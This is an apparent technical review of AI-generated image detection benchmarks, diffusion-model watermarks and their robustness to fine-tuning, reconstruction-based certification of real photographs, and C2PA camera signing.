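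Cao and colleagues also generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and with Realistic Vision, a realism fine-tune of it, using identical prompts, seeds and settings. Most detectors did much worse on the fine-tune, while PROBE's accuracy stayed high. But in Hashmi and colleagues' benchmark, PROBE scored no higher than 76% on Boreal FLUX.2. Cao and colleagues' results, given below as balanced accuracy, show a similar weakness on FLUX even without a realism adapter.

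| Detector | Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, trained on reproduced photographs | 99.7% | 88.1% | 49.3% |
| B-Free | 97.9% | 94.7% | 65.3% |
| DDA | 93.6% | 88.4% | 78.1% |
| DINOv2 with PROBE | 98.3% | 97.5% | 66.8% |

All four detectors were trained on images from Stable Diffusion 2.1. PROBE raised DINOv2's score on FLUX by 17.5 points to 66.8%, but about a third of its answers were still wrong. Training on images from one model family therefore seems to help detectors much more with related models and fine-tunes than with a new family.

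### Off-the-shelf and retrained detectors in late 2026

In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 26 recent generators, 16 of them open, with 12 dating from 2026. They first ran fifteen detectors with the weights their developers had published. Accuracy ranged from 38.8% to 55.4%, where 50% is chance. AIDE, SAFE and BSF flagged at most 0.2% of the synthetic images. A different cut-off would not have helped these detectors, because their scores barely separated real images from synthetic ones.

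The researchers then retrained the detectors on 5% of the benchmark, about 240 synthetic images per generator, and tested them on the rest. They also trained their own small detector, MAFDNet. Finally, they ran the retrained detectors on two datasets that other groups built, DailyBench and the newly generated part of a benchmark called Treasure. The table gives accuracy for five detectors.

| Detector | Off the shelf | Retrained, same generators | Retrained, DailyBench | Retrained, Treasure |
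|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 49.7% | 87.1% | 52.3% | 64.1% |
| LTD | 50.0% | 87.1% | 51.9% | 66.3% |
| CNND | 52.8% | 84.8% | 66.1% | 68.0% |
| NPR | 51.8% | 70.5% | 63.1% | 67.9% |
| MAFDNet | none | 88.5% | 69.8% | 68.3% |

The second column shows how well detectors do on generators they trained on. The gain there is large for so few images. Even CNND, a design from 2020, reached 84.8%. On the outside datasets, no detector exceeded 69.8%.

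Part of this drop came from errors on real images, which new generators do not explain. On DailyBench, AIDE flagged 83.9% of synthetic images, close to its 88.2% on AIGI-26, but the share of real images it wrongly flagged rose from 13.9% to 79.3%. LTD wrongly flagged 90.1% of real images. Ding and colleagues took all their real images from one collection, LAION-Aesthetics, so the detectors may have learned what that collection looks like and treated other real pictures as synthetic. Training on more generators would not fix this, though training on more varied photographs might. NPR's drop came from missing more synthetic images, as its recall fell from 69.8% to 49.1% while its false alarms declined slightly.

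A second comparison is more favourable. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* presents a detector called FOX and tests it on 33 generators that were not in its training data. The main comparison covers 14 of those generators and uses AUROC, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The researchers retrained several existing detectors on the same data as FOX.

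| Detector | AUROC off the shelf | AUROC retrained |
|---|---|---|
| RINE | 63.8 | 87.9 |
| SPAI | 81.2 | 82.9 |
| B-Free | 93.3 | 91.4 |
| DINO-MAC | none | 93.7 |
| FOX | none | 97.4 |

Retraining greatly improved RINE but slightly worsened B-Free, which was already good. Off-the-shelf detectors look much better here than in Ding and colleagues' test, partly because that test did not include B-Free and partly because the 14 generators here include older ones such as DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2.

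The result for FOX counts against the view that detectors mainly need to train on many generators. A single model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, produced 98.4% of the 360,000 synthetic images in FOX's training data. Much of FOX's success seems to come from DINOv3, the pretrained vision model it builds on. When each vision model was frozen and only a small classifier was trained on top, DINOv3 averaged 98.8 on five unfamiliar generators, compared with 88.1 for CLIP.

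The choice of when to stop training also mattered. The researchers trained an adapter for DINOv3 and chose the stopping point by its score on images like those in training. That score was a nearly perfect 99.9, but the average on the five unfamiliar generators was 95.0, lower than with DINOv3 frozen. Choosing the stopping point by performance on a separate collection raised the average to 99.7. A detector can therefore get worse on unfamiliar generators while its scores on familiar kinds of images improve.

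FOX averaged 96.1 over all 33 generators and 93.4 over the 14 released after December 2024. Despite these averages, it failed on FLUX.2 Klein 9B, an open-weight model, where it scored 53.6. On Adobe's Firefly, its AUROC was 90.0, but its accuracy at the standard cut-off was only 58.7%. It ranked the images fairly well, but the cut-off was wrong for Firefly. An operator could adjust the cut-off using labelled examples from Firefly, but would first have to know that Firefly images were arriving.

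Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Fleet* that no fixed detector will keep up and that developers should plan for frequent small updates. In their tests, detectors that were close to perfect on GenImage did very badly on recent closed models, with accuracy as low as 0.12% on images from Google's Nano Banana Pro. Their detector, Fleet, can learn from a handful of new examples while changing little in how it represents real images, which is meant to prevent new false alarms. Ten examples from the image model Seedream 4.0 raised its accuracy on that model from 20.4% to 73.1%.

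Updating this way suits public fine-tunes because a defender can download an adapter and generate ten examples within minutes. However, more than a quarter of the detector's answers were still wrong after the update, and the update cannot begin until someone has identified images from the new model.

Cost may also limit which detectors a platform can run. Gushchin and colleagues report that one entry in the NTIRE competition, which combined two vision models with 7 billion parameters each, processed 2.21 images a second on an A100, a data-centre GPU. At that speed, a platform that receives a billion images a day would need about 5,200 of these GPUs running constantly, or far fewer if it checked only the pictures that spread widely. Small detectors, such as MAFDNet with about a million parameters, are much cheaper to run.

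### Fakes that circulated as evidence

Most of these benchmarks consist of images that researchers generated for the purpose. *WildAIGC-Bench*, from October 2026, instead contains 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many of them in support of false claims about public events. It also has 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Language models searched news outlets, fact-checking sites and social posts for candidates, and human reviewers checked the evidence for every image. The researchers did not use detectors to choose images, so they did not select for fakes that are easy or hard to detect.

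They tested ten visual detectors, six multimodal models specialised in forensics, and eight general-purpose multimodal models of the kind behind chatbots. They gave the general-purpose models only the image and asked for a verdict with a short reason. The table shows the average for each group.

| Group | Recall | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy | Best in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual detectors | 27.6% | 11.6% | 58.0% | B-Free, 66.6% |
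| Forensic multimodal models | 38.7% | 17.8% | 60.4% | UniGenDet, 67.7% |
| General multimodal models | 51.9% | 5.6% | 73.1% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 79.2% |

All ten visual detectors did worse on this benchmark than their average across eight others. PE-518, a detector that the researchers trained themselves, averaged 95.0% on the other eight but scored 60.6% on this one. Its training data included part of one of the eight, WildRF, but its average without WildRF is still 94.4%. PE-518 rarely labelled a real photograph as fake, with a false-positive rate of 1.7%, but it detected only 22.8% of the fakes. A lower cut-off would have detected more fakes but would not have made up the whole difference, because AUROC, which does not depend on the cut-off, also fell for every visual detector, by between 7 and 45 points.

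For 222 of the 600 images, at least three quarters of the 24 systems passed a fake as real. Combining different kinds of detector caught more fakes. Gemini caught 45 of the 94 fakes that all ten visual detectors missed, and B-Free caught 79 that Gemini missed. But flagging an image if either detector in a pair flags it also combines their false alarms. This rule improved on the general model's balanced accuracy in 35 of the 80 pairs of a visual detector and a general model.

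The general models can also use knowledge about the world, so their lead does not necessarily mean that they are better at finding traces of generation. For example, Kimi K3 flagged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire in question. The researchers acknowledge that some models' training data may also have included these images or articles debunking them.

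Text and logos around a picture help the general models too. For 126 of the fakes, the benchmark has both the original post and a version cropped to the picture. Cropping lowered the general models' recall by an average of 12.8 points and raised that of visual detectors by 5.0. The general models lost the most, 44.8 points, on 12 posts where cropping removed both a sign of AI generation, such as a watermark from the video generator Sora, and text about the claim. The scores in the table are for the cropped versions, so the general models lead even without this help.

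Local edits were especially hard to detect. The benchmark pairs 20 edited images with their original photographs, and in 17 pairs most systems accepted both versions. None of the 24 systems distinguished the versions in one pair, where the edit removed two parked vehicles from a picture that someone then submitted as proof of having cleared a fire hazard.

*WildAIGC-Bench* cannot isolate the effect of realism fine-tuning, because the generator behind an image is often unknown, many items are edited photographs, and most have passed through social media or news sites. A low score may reflect compression or a small edited area instead of fine-tuning. The benchmark is still good evidence that high scores on existing benchmarks do not carry over to the fakes that newsrooms and fact-checkers encounter.

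This result appears to conflict with the 86.5% recall that Livernoche and colleagues reported on election pictures. Their detector was not among the ten, so it might have done better than the others. But their test set also excluded uncertain cases and relied partly on what an experienced person could spot, whereas the reviewers for WildAIGC-Bench could include a flawless-looking fake if its creator had admitted to making it or an investigation had exposed it.

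### What a flag means when fakes are rare

Benchmarks usually contain about as many synthetic images as real ones, but a newsroom or platform may receive far more real images than synthetic ones. Suppose it uses B-Free to check 10,000 images, 5% of which are synthetic. B-Free had the best balanced accuracy of any visual detector on *WildAIGC-Bench*, with a recall of 36.3% and a false-positive rate of 3.1%. At those rates, it would correctly flag about 182 of the 500 synthetic images and wrongly flag about 297 of the 9,500 real ones, so only 38% of the flagged images would be synthetic.

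In general, if π is the share of images that are synthetic, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is:

πr / ( πr + (1 − π)f )

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on π, the proportion of images that are synthetic. With the same detector, about 92% of flags would be correct if half the images were synthetic, but only about 10% if one in a hundred were. A fact-checker who examines only suspicious pictures can therefore rely on a flag much more than a platform that scans every upload.

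The absence of a flag is also weak evidence that an image is real. B-Free would pass 9,521 of the 10,000 images, and 318 of those would be synthetic, so passing would lower the chance that an image is synthetic only from 5% to 3.3%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, with a recall of 60.0% and a false-positive rate of 1.6%, would flag 300 synthetic images and about 149 real ones. Two thirds of its flags would be correct, but it would still miss 200 synthetic images.

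These calculations assume that the synthetic images are as hard to detect as the benchmark's. Ordinary AI pictures that nobody has tried to pass off as real may be easier to detect, which would raise the recall. The 297 false flags would not change, since they depend only on the real photographs.

### How well people do unaided

People, the obvious alternative to an unreliable detector, also make many mistakes. In the survey by Livernoche and colleagues, participants judged 71.4% of images correctly overall. They recognised 87.9% of images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, released in 2022, and 81.1% of those from Grok 2. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1-dev and GPT Image 1, the figures were between 68% and 71%, compared with 49% for Imagen 3. Each of the 100 participants saw two images from each generator, so each generator's figure is based on about 200 judgements and has a standard error of up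 to 3.5 points. The differences among the middle three could therefore be due to chance.

Participants did better than some published detectors on the same pictures. A detector built on CLIP averaged 52.4%, and another averaged 41.7% because it wrongly flagged every photograph as synthetic. Only detectors with more suitable training data did better than the participants.

The survey included no realism fine-tunes. FLUX.1-dev is the closest comparison, and its fine-tunes produce images that look considerably more like photographs than its own, so people would probably recognise fewer of them. The participants also knew that they were looking for fakes, unlike someone scrolling through a news feed. The reviewers for *WildAIGC-Bench* accepted a picture as synthetic only if they had evidence about that particular picture beyond its appearance, such as an admission by its creator, an original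 photograph that someone had altered, or a published investigation.

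## Whether a watermark survives fine-tuning

A watermark does not depend on how realistic an image looks, so it could identify a synthetic image that people and detectors mistake for a photograph. But people who download an open-weight model may change it before generating images, and whether the watermark survives depends largely on which part of the system adds it.

| Part that adds the watermark | In the downloaded weights? | Changed by an ordinary LoRA adapter? |
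|---|---|---|
| Separate software, after generation | No | No |
| The program that draws the starting noise | No | No, but the watermark may become harder to read |
| The decoder | Yes | No |
| The denoiser | Yes | Yes |

### Watermarks outside the weights

The original open release of Stable Diffusion used separate software to mark each finished picture, and the example watermark in the FLUX.2 code is also outside the weights. An adapter cannot affect this kind of mark, because the software runs after the model has finished. However, Lee and Cho (2026) point out in *Diffusion-Generated Image Watermarking* that a user can still omit the marking step.

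Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading put the watermark in the random noise that generation starts from. Tree-Ring writes a secret pattern into the frequencies of the noise. Gaussian Shading encodes a message (256 bits in Lee and Cho's comparison) while keeping the noise statistically like ordinary Gaussian noise. To check an image, the detector runs the diffusion process backwards to estimate the starting noise, then looks for the pattern or message. This takes about four seconds per image.

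These watermarks can be very durable. Lee and Cho report tests in which an editing program based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 remade pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector still found Gaussian Shading in 98% of the edited pictures. It found Tree-Ring in only 32%, though Tree-Ring was already hard to detect before editing.

For open weights, though, watermarking the noise has the same drawback as using separate software. The program generates new noise for each picture, so the downloaded files don't contain the mark. In *SleeperMark*, a paper on watermarking the denoiser, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024) consider noise-based methods ineffective once an adversary has full access to the model.

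Lee and Cho conjecture that fine-tuning could also make a noise-based watermark harder to read. An adapter leaves the starting noise unchanged but alters how the model turns it into a picture, so a detector that reverses the process with the original model may recover the wrong noise. They propose testing this by generating pictures with both the original and the fine-tuned model, then reversing the process for each set with both models.

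### How Stable Signature marks the decoder

Stable Signature, which Fernandez and colleagues published in 2023, stores the watermark in the decoder's weights. The developer first trains two small networks together. One hides a 48-bit message in a picture by changing it faintly. The other, the extractor, learns to recover the message even after the picture has been cropped, compressed or otherwise altered. Once the extractor is reliable, the developer discards the network that hides messages.

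On unmarked photographs, some bits of the extractor's raw output are biased towards 0 or 1, and certain bits tend to change together. Fernandez and colleagues correct the output so that each bit is about equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the other bits are. They later rely on this to calculate the false-positive rate.

The developer then chooses one signature, m, and fine-tunes the image model's decoder to produce it. The autoencoder compresses a training picture into a latent, the decoder turns the latent back into a picture, and the extractor reads a message m′ from the result. Training reduces the loss

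L = Lₘ(m, m′) + λLᵢ

Lₘ is large when the extracted bits differ from the signature. Lᵢ measures the visible difference between the new picture and the one the original decoder makes from the same latent. λ sets the balance between Lₘ and Lᵢ. This fine-tuning uses fewer than 500 pictures and takes about a minute on one GPU. The developer can then release the marked decoder in place of the original.

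Fernandez and colleagues tested the method on their own 2.2-billion-parameter image model. At a calculated false-positive rate of one in a billion, they found the signature in 99% of unaltered images, 84% of images cropped to a tenth of the picture, and 65% of images that had been cropped, brightened and JPEG-compressed.

### How many bits have to match

A watermark reader that requires at least 41 of 48 bits to match, the threshold given earlier, wrongly accepts about three in ten million unmarked images. *Beyond Semantic Prompts* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same threshold because it is the lowest that keeps the false-positive rate below one in a million. A platform that receives a million real photographs a day would expect about one false alarm every three days, compared with 52,000 a day using the detector OmniAID.

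That calculation assumes that the bits extracted from real photographs behave like independent coin tosses. The supplement to *SleeperMark* (2025) reports a test of this assumption on 10,000 photographs, using that method's own extractor. Each bit averaged close to 0.5, and the bits showed little correlation with each other. These results support the assumption, but the sample is far too small to measure a rate of three in ten million directly.

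The same threshold determines how many marked images the reader misses. If it reads each bit correctly with probability q, the share of marked images that pass is:

P = Σ C(48, k) · qᵏ · (1 − q)⁴⁸⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 41 to 48

Here C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose which k bits match.

| Bits read correctly | Marked images that pass |
|---|---|
| 95% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 85% | 57% |
| 80% | 23% |
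| 70% | 1% |

At an accuracy of 80% per bit, an average of 38.4 bits match, so most marked images fall short of the threshold of 41. A fine-tune could therefore leave most of the signal in place and still make the watermark useless at this threshold. These figures apply if every image is equally easy to read, but in practice some are harder, particularly those with large uniform areas.

An operator could detect some of these images by accepting more false alarms. At 80% bit accuracy, about 64% of images would pass a threshold of 38. The false-positive rate would rise a hundredfold to about 31 per million photographs, which is still very low for a detector.

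If 1,000 models each had their own signature, a detector would have 1,000 chances to find a false match in every photograph. To keep the overall false-positive rate below one in a million, Fernandez and colleagues raise the threshold to 44 matching bits. At 90% bit accuracy, only about 47% of marked images would then be detected. A shared signature would avoid this loss but would not show which model made a picture.

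### Decoder watermarks with ordinary adapters

Common training scripts attach a LoRA adapter to the denoiser, so the adapter should leave a decoder watermark intact. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *LoRA-Key* by combining Stable Signature with adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4, some trained to imitate an artistic style and others to depict a particular subject. They generated images from 3,000 prompts for each adapter. The watermark reader recovered 99.4% of the bits with the style adapters and 98.3% with the subject adapters. To the two decimal places reported, it detected every image at a false-positive rate of one in a million.

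Ordinary alterations such as resizing, blurring, added noise and JPEG compression reduced detection more than the adapters did. After these alterations, the share of images detected fell to an average of 72% for the style adapters and 67% for the subject adapters. Pictures on social media have often been altered in some of these ways, so a detector would miss many that carry a decoder watermark even if nobody had tampered with the model.

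In later tests, Wang, Guo and colleagues removed decoder watermarks by deliberate fine-tuning, which Fernandez and colleagues had found difficult to do without visibly damaging the images. The later result supports Hashmi and colleagues' objection that further fine-tuning can remove watermarks from open-weight models.

### Content watermarks and ownership watermarks in the denoiser

A watermark is hardest to keep in the denoiser, because most fine-tuning changes the denoiser. Researchers have put content watermarks there, which appear in every generated image, as well as ownership watermarks. An ownership watermark need not appear in ordinary images, but it shows that one model derives from another, which helps a developer when someone copies their model or breaches its licence.

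*AquaLoRA* (2024) describes a content watermark. Its developers train a LoRA adapter that makes the denoiser produce images containing a hidden message, then merge the adapter into the model's weights. *SleeperMark* and the older method WatermarkDM are ownership watermarks. Each appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger, a rare string of characters chosen by the owner. A model marked with WatermarkDM then produces a specific stored picture, while one marked with SleeperMark produces a normal-looking picture with a hidden 48-bit message.

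To build SleeperMark, Wang, Guo and colleagues first turn the message into a fixed pattern of small changes to the latent, δ. They then fine-tune the denoiser. At any step, the denoiser's output implies an estimate of the finished latent. Let z and z₀ be the estimates of the new and original models for an ordinary prompt, and z* and z₀* their estimates for the same prompt with the trigger. Training reduces:

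L = ηw₁‖z* − (z₀* + δ)‖² + w₂‖z* − z₀*‖² + ‖z − z₀‖²

The first term trains the model to add the pattern when given the trigger. Its weight w₁ is large near the end of generation, when the picture is almost free of noise. The second term keeps the early steps the same as in the original model, and its weight w₂ is large at the beginning. The third term keeps ordinary prompts free of the watermark, and η balances the watermark's strength against changes to the picture.

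The researchers marked Stable Diffusion 1.4 with each method and then fine-tuned it in three common ways. They trained LoRA adapters on about 1,200 pictures in the style of the cartoon *Naruto*. They used DreamBooth, which adjusts the whole denoiser to depict a particular subject, such as one person's dog. They also trained a ControlNet, an added network that makes the model follow an outline drawing. The table gives the share of test images in which they found the watermark, with a false-positive rate of at most one in a million. All test images for WatermarkDM and SleeperMark came from prompts containing the trigger.

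| Fine-tuning | AquaLoRA | WatermarkDM | SleeperMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 88.3% | 99.9% |
| LoRA, 20 steps | 81.8% | 87.5% | 99.9% |
| LoRA, 200 steps | 0.1% | 74.2% | 99.8% |
| LoRA, 2,000 steps | 0% | 0% | 99.2% |
| DreamBooth, 200 steps | 3.2% | 88.9% | 99.9% |
| DreamBooth, 1,000 steps | 0.3% | 21.0% | 93.4% |
| ControlNet, 20,000 steps | 0% | 0% | 95.5% |

The LoRA figures are for rank 20, close to the earlier rank-16 example. Larger adapters, up to rank 640, gave similar results. The AquaLoRA watermark disappeared almost completely within 200 fine-tuning steps, and the longest-trained version of the realism adapter Boreal was trained for 1,000. If a developer released an open model with this kind of watermark, a hobbyist who fine-tuned the model could erase the mark without knowing it was there.

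*A Recipe for Watermarking Diffusion Models* (2023), which introduced WatermarkDM, reports that the stored picture still appeared after DreamBooth fine-tuning, but in the later tests the picture appeared much less reliably after longer training. In *RoMa* (2025), Xie, Min and colleagues also describe vulnerability to fine-tuning as a common weakness of existing ownership watermarks.

### Why the trigger helps

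A fine-tuner's training pictures normally have no watermark. Training rewards the denoiser for reproducing them accurately, so a mark that appears in every image counts as an error to correct. This would explain why AquaLoRA fades so quickly. SleeperMark avoids the problem because the fine-tuner's captions don't contain the secret trigger, so training should change the model's response to it very little. Its developers suggest a related explanation in the supplement, which is that the trigger's effect has nothing to do with the picture's content.

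If this is right, SleeperMark's reliance on a trigger protects the watermark but also makes it useless for checking pictures found online. Someone who makes a fake news photograph will not include the owner's trigger in the prompt, so the picture will contain no message.

Adding a separately trained adapter to a watermarked model damages the watermark less than training on that model does. When Wang, Wang and colleagues added adapters to a model marked with AquaLoRA, the watermark was still detected in 73% of images with a subject adapter and 75% with a style adapter. A content watermark in the denoiser might therefore survive adapters that hobbyists had trained on an unmarked copy. But if a developer released only marked weights, hobbyists would have to train on those, and AquaLoRA's watermark disappeared under that kind of training.

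Lee and Cho conjecture that a watermark's survival depends more on whether fine-tuning changes the parts of the model that produce it than on how many weights change. The results for Stable Signature and AquaLoRA fit this conjecture. SleeperMark is harder to reconcile with it, because the watermark is stored in some of the same attention layers that the test adapters modified. An analysis in the SleeperMark paper's supplement suggests that the overlap may be smaller than it looks. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole model, the changes that worked against the watermark were mainly in layers that had contributed little to creating it.

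A developer can also add the watermark last, by merging AquaLoRA into a model that someone has already fine-tuned. The mark would then have to survive only later changes. A realism fine-tuner or a model host could do this before publishing a model. However, Wang, Guo and colleagues found visible purple artefacts in AquaLoRA's images, which people who fine-tune for realism may be unwilling to accept.

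### Merging and compression

Many people change a model without training it. They merge in adapters from other users, or quantise the model, storing its weights at lower precision so that it fits on a smaller graphics card. Shi and colleagues tested both changes on a watermark in the denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

The method is meant for a hosted service. The company adds special words to each paying customer's prompt, and these words specify a 48-bit code that identifies the customer. The denoiser hides the code in the picture. A modified decoder produces a clear picture if all the words are present, a blurred one for trial users and a black one if the words are missing. When neither the model nor the pictures had been changed, the code reader detected the code in 99% of images.

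Quantisation had almost no effect on the watermark. Even at four bits per weight, the reader recovered more than 98% of the code's bits and detected nearly every image. Setting the smallest 70% of weights in each layer to zero also made little difference. With up to four style adapters merged in, bit accuracy and the detection rate both stayed above 90%.

These results suggest that the compressed models people run at home could keep a watermark in their weights. Shi and colleagues did not test whether the watermark would survive further training. The method also depends on a company controlling the prompt, but someone running the model at home would write the whole prompt, including any words meant to identify them.

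### Proving where a model came from

Ownership watermarks have improved faster than content watermarks. In *Cert-LAS*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) train Stable Diffusion 1.4 so that its pictures for a simple prompt such as "cat" look normal to people but mislead a secret classifier. To test a suspect model, a trusted authority obtains its weights and makes many copies of the model, adding a little random noise to the weights of each. If pictures from these copies mislead the classifier significantly more often than pictures from an unmarked model, the authority concludes that the suspect model derives from the marked one.

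The method's test is mathematically guaranteed to succeed if the suspect model's weights have moved less than a calculated distance from the marked ones and certain other conditions hold. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the whole denoiser for 2,000 steps on each of four image collections, and their watermark's detection rate stayed at or above 99.1%. They repeated the experiment with SleeperMark, whose rate stayed above 98%. This supports the original SleeperMark results, although two of the researchers worked on both papers.

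Qi and colleagues also found that they could damage SleeperMark with far smaller changes to the weights when they chose the changes for that purpose than when they made them at random. The watermark's survival in ordinary fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that it would withstand a deliberate attempt to remove it.

LoRA-Key protects adapters instead of base models. An adapter's creator trains a separate watermark adapter once, then adds its weights to every adapter they publish. The watermark has no trigger, so it appears in ordinary pictures made with the adapter. Wang, Wang and colleagues detected it in essentially all their test images, including resized, compressed or otherwise altered ones. They also report that it survives further fine-tuning and combination with other adapters.

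LoRA-Key is meant to prove ownership, but it could also serve as a content watermark for realism adapters, since it marks every picture. Adapter makers would have to opt in, and someone would have to run a reader for the public. At present each creator keeps the reader private, and a platform checking for thousands of creators' codes would need a stricter threshold.

### The missing test on realism fine-tunes

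None of these experiments used a realism fine-tune of a current image model, and most used Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, which date from 2022. Qi and colleagues came closest by fine-tuning on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity face photographs. After 2,000 steps, they still detected SleeperMark in 98.4% of images. This result is encouraging for a company that wants to trace its model, but SleeperMark does not mark ordinary pictures. Lee and Cho also describe the evidence on fine-tuning as limited to individual methods.

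Results from these older models may not apply to newer ones. SleeperMark, for example, uses particular layers of a U-Net, the type of network in early versions of Stable Diffusion, whereas FLUX uses a transformer with a different arrangement of layers. Realism fine-tunes might also make a decoder watermark easier to read, because they tend to add pores, grain and busy backgrounds, and Fernandez and colleagues found that their decoder hides most of the signal in textured areas. Nobody in these studies measured this effect.

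A suitable test would start with a current open model such as FLUX.2 and put a content watermark in its decoder and, in a separate copy, in its denoiser. Researchers would then generate images from each marked model in four conditions:

- without an adapter
- with a realism adapter that someone had trained on the unmarked model
- with a realism adapter trained on the marked model, using the same pictures
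- with an adapter of the same size trained on the marked model to teach an unrelated style

Comparing the last two would show whether realism has any effect beyond that of fine-tuning in general. Every condition should use the same prompts and random seeds and, as Lee and Cho recommend, the same secret key, reader and threshold. The main result would be the share of images detected at a false-positive rate of one in a million, before and after ordinary JPEG compression. With 1,000 images in each condition, the standard error would be at most 1.6 percentage points, small enough to tell a mark that survives from one that disappears, as AquaLoRA's did. The researchers would also need people to rate the images for realism, since little could be learned from a watermark's survival if the fine-tuning had failed to make the images more realistic.

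## Proving that real images are real

A watermark can show that a picture is synthetic, but a picture without one may still be synthetic, so proving that a photograph is real requires other evidence. One proposal is to test whether any known generator could have produced the picture. Another is to have the camera sign each picture when it is taken.

### Certification by reconstruction

Hashmi and colleagues' tool tests a picture by trying to copy it with each generator in a chosen set. The tool captions the picture and uses the caption as the prompt. It then runs each generator backwards, from the picture to a starting noise that could have led to it, and forwards again to make a copy. Generators usually copy synthetic images more faithfully than photographs. If any copy is close, someone could have generated the picture, so the tool abstains. If no copy is close, it certifies the picture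 as authentic.

The program compares the picture with its copy in four ways. PSNR measures differences between pixels, SSIM compares local structure, LPIPS estimates how different the two images look, and CLIP compares their content. The program combines the results into a similarity s and converts that into an authenticity score a between 0 and 1:

s = −0.0181 · PSNR + 1.380 · SSIM − 4.058 · (1 − LPIPS) + 8.066 · CLIP

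a = 1 / (1 + e^(0.9s))

A faithful copy generally gives a high s and a low a. The decision rule is to certify the picture only if, for every generator G in the set:

a_G ≥ τ_G

The threshold τ_G is the score that 99% of generated calibration images fall below, so at most about 1% of generated images should get a certificate. Hashmi and colleagues count a certified fake as a "false positive", the reverse of the usual sense.

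The rule is strict enough that a photograph with average measurements would get no certificate at the threshold for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which is 0.0365. The formula gives a score of about 0.022 for the average measurements of real photographs and about 0.016 for those of generated images. Hashmi and colleagues write that their tool still recognises real photographs at the 1% error rate, where most of the detectors they tested certify almost none. They do not report what share of known real photographs it certifies, which a newsroom would most want to know.

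Photographs are most likely to pass if they contain fine text, low contrast or complicated structure, which are hard for generators to copy. A photograph of a crowded street is therefore more likely to pass than one of a face against a plain wall, even if the same camera took both.

The tool resisted deliberate tampering better than the detectors did. When the researchers made tiny pixel changes to mislead each of the twenty detectors, every detector's accuracy fell below 2%. They recalibrated their own tool on altered images, which raised the threshold for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium to 0.038 and kept the error rate at 1% for that type of change. They warn that a different or stronger attack might still succeed.

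Checking one image against one generator takes 11.67 seconds on a professional graphics card. Checking it against five takes about a minute, which is acceptable for a photograph that a court or newsroom has to examine. Checking it against all 4,763 community models that Park and Owens collected would take more than 15 hours on the same card.

### What the Reddit result measures

Hashmi and colleagues also collected 3,000 images from Reddit and counted how many scored above the threshold for each of five generators.

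| Generator | Year | Threshold | Reddit images above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2022 | 0.015 | 1,116 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 2024 | 0.0365 | 61 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 2024 | 0.0365 | 64 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 2024 | 0.035 | 79 |
| FLUX.1-dev with Realism LoRA | 2024 | 0.038 | 55 |

They conclude that the share of certifiable images fell from 37.2% to at most 2.63% within two years of generator releases, and they expect it to keep falling. In their abstract, they describe the 1,116 images as resistant to reproduction by a 2022 generator.

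The researchers copied every Reddit image with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and then compared the same 3,000 scores with five thresholds. The paper acknowledges in its results section that the counts measure sensitivity to the threshold and do not compare the generators' ability to reproduce the images. Only the count of 61 comes from using that model's own threshold. The researchers did not copy the images with Stable Diffusion 2.1 or FLUX.1. An older model would probably make worse copies, so the true number for 2022 could be higher than 1,116.

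The sample also makes the percentages hard to apply to photographs. The researchers searched Reddit using nine groups of keywords, including AI art, clickbait thumbnails, hateful memes, propaganda and people's faces. The results included screenshots and digital artwork, and nobody established which images were real. Some were presumably AI-generated, and the tool should not certify those. The 2% is therefore not the share of genuine photographs that can still be certified.

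Fewer photographs may qualify as generators improve, because the method depends on generators failing to copy them. Certificates have to expire for the same reason. Each one lists the generators tested, the thresholds and the date, so an operator can check the picture again when a new model comes out and revoke the certificate if that model can copy the picture.

### The missing case of fine-tuned generators

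The study assumes that forgers do not fine-tune generators. Hashmi and colleagues justify this by limiting the forger's computing power, since a forger with unlimited computing power could defeat any such test. But fine-tuning takes little computing power. Training hugovntr's realism adapter took about an hour, and a forger who downloads Boreal does not have to train anything.

An operator can add a public fine-tune to the set of generators, as the researchers did with XLabs AI's Realism LoRA. That adapter had the highest threshold of the five, and using it instead of the FLUX.1 threshold cut the number of qualifying Reddit images from 79 to 55. The difference may be partly due to chance, because the 99th percentile depends on a few high-scoring images. Only ten of the 1,000 calibration images lie above it.

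The method calls for calibration images from the generator under test, but the set the paper describes came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, XL and 3, DALL·E 3 and Midjourney 6. If the FLUX.1 thresholds came from that set, the paper has not shown that the 1% error rate holds for images from FLUX.1 or its realism adapter.

Private fine-tunes are harder to account for, because the tool's operator cannot run them. The tool should still rarely certify their images as real if the public base model can reproduce them closely, which is plausible if kudzueye is right that FLUX.1 can already produce ordinary snapshots. Researchers could check by generating images with Boreal, testing them against FLUX.1 alone and counting how many are certified as real. A rate well above 1% would mean that a private realism fine-tune could produce fakes that the tool certifies. Hashmi and colleagues do not report this experiment.

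### How a camera signs a picture

A camera can sign its pictures, and checking the signature does not depend on how well generators imitate photographs. When a camera that supports the C2PA standard takes a picture, it computes a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the bytes it covers. The camera puts the hash in the manifest, a record of the picture's origin and edits, and signs the manifest with a private key. A certificate identifies the signer and contains the matching public key.

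To check the picture, a program verifies the signature with the public key, looks for the signer on a trust list and recomputes the hash to see whether it matches. If all three checks succeed, the protected content has not changed since it was signed. The statements in the manifest may still be inaccurate, as the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) points out.

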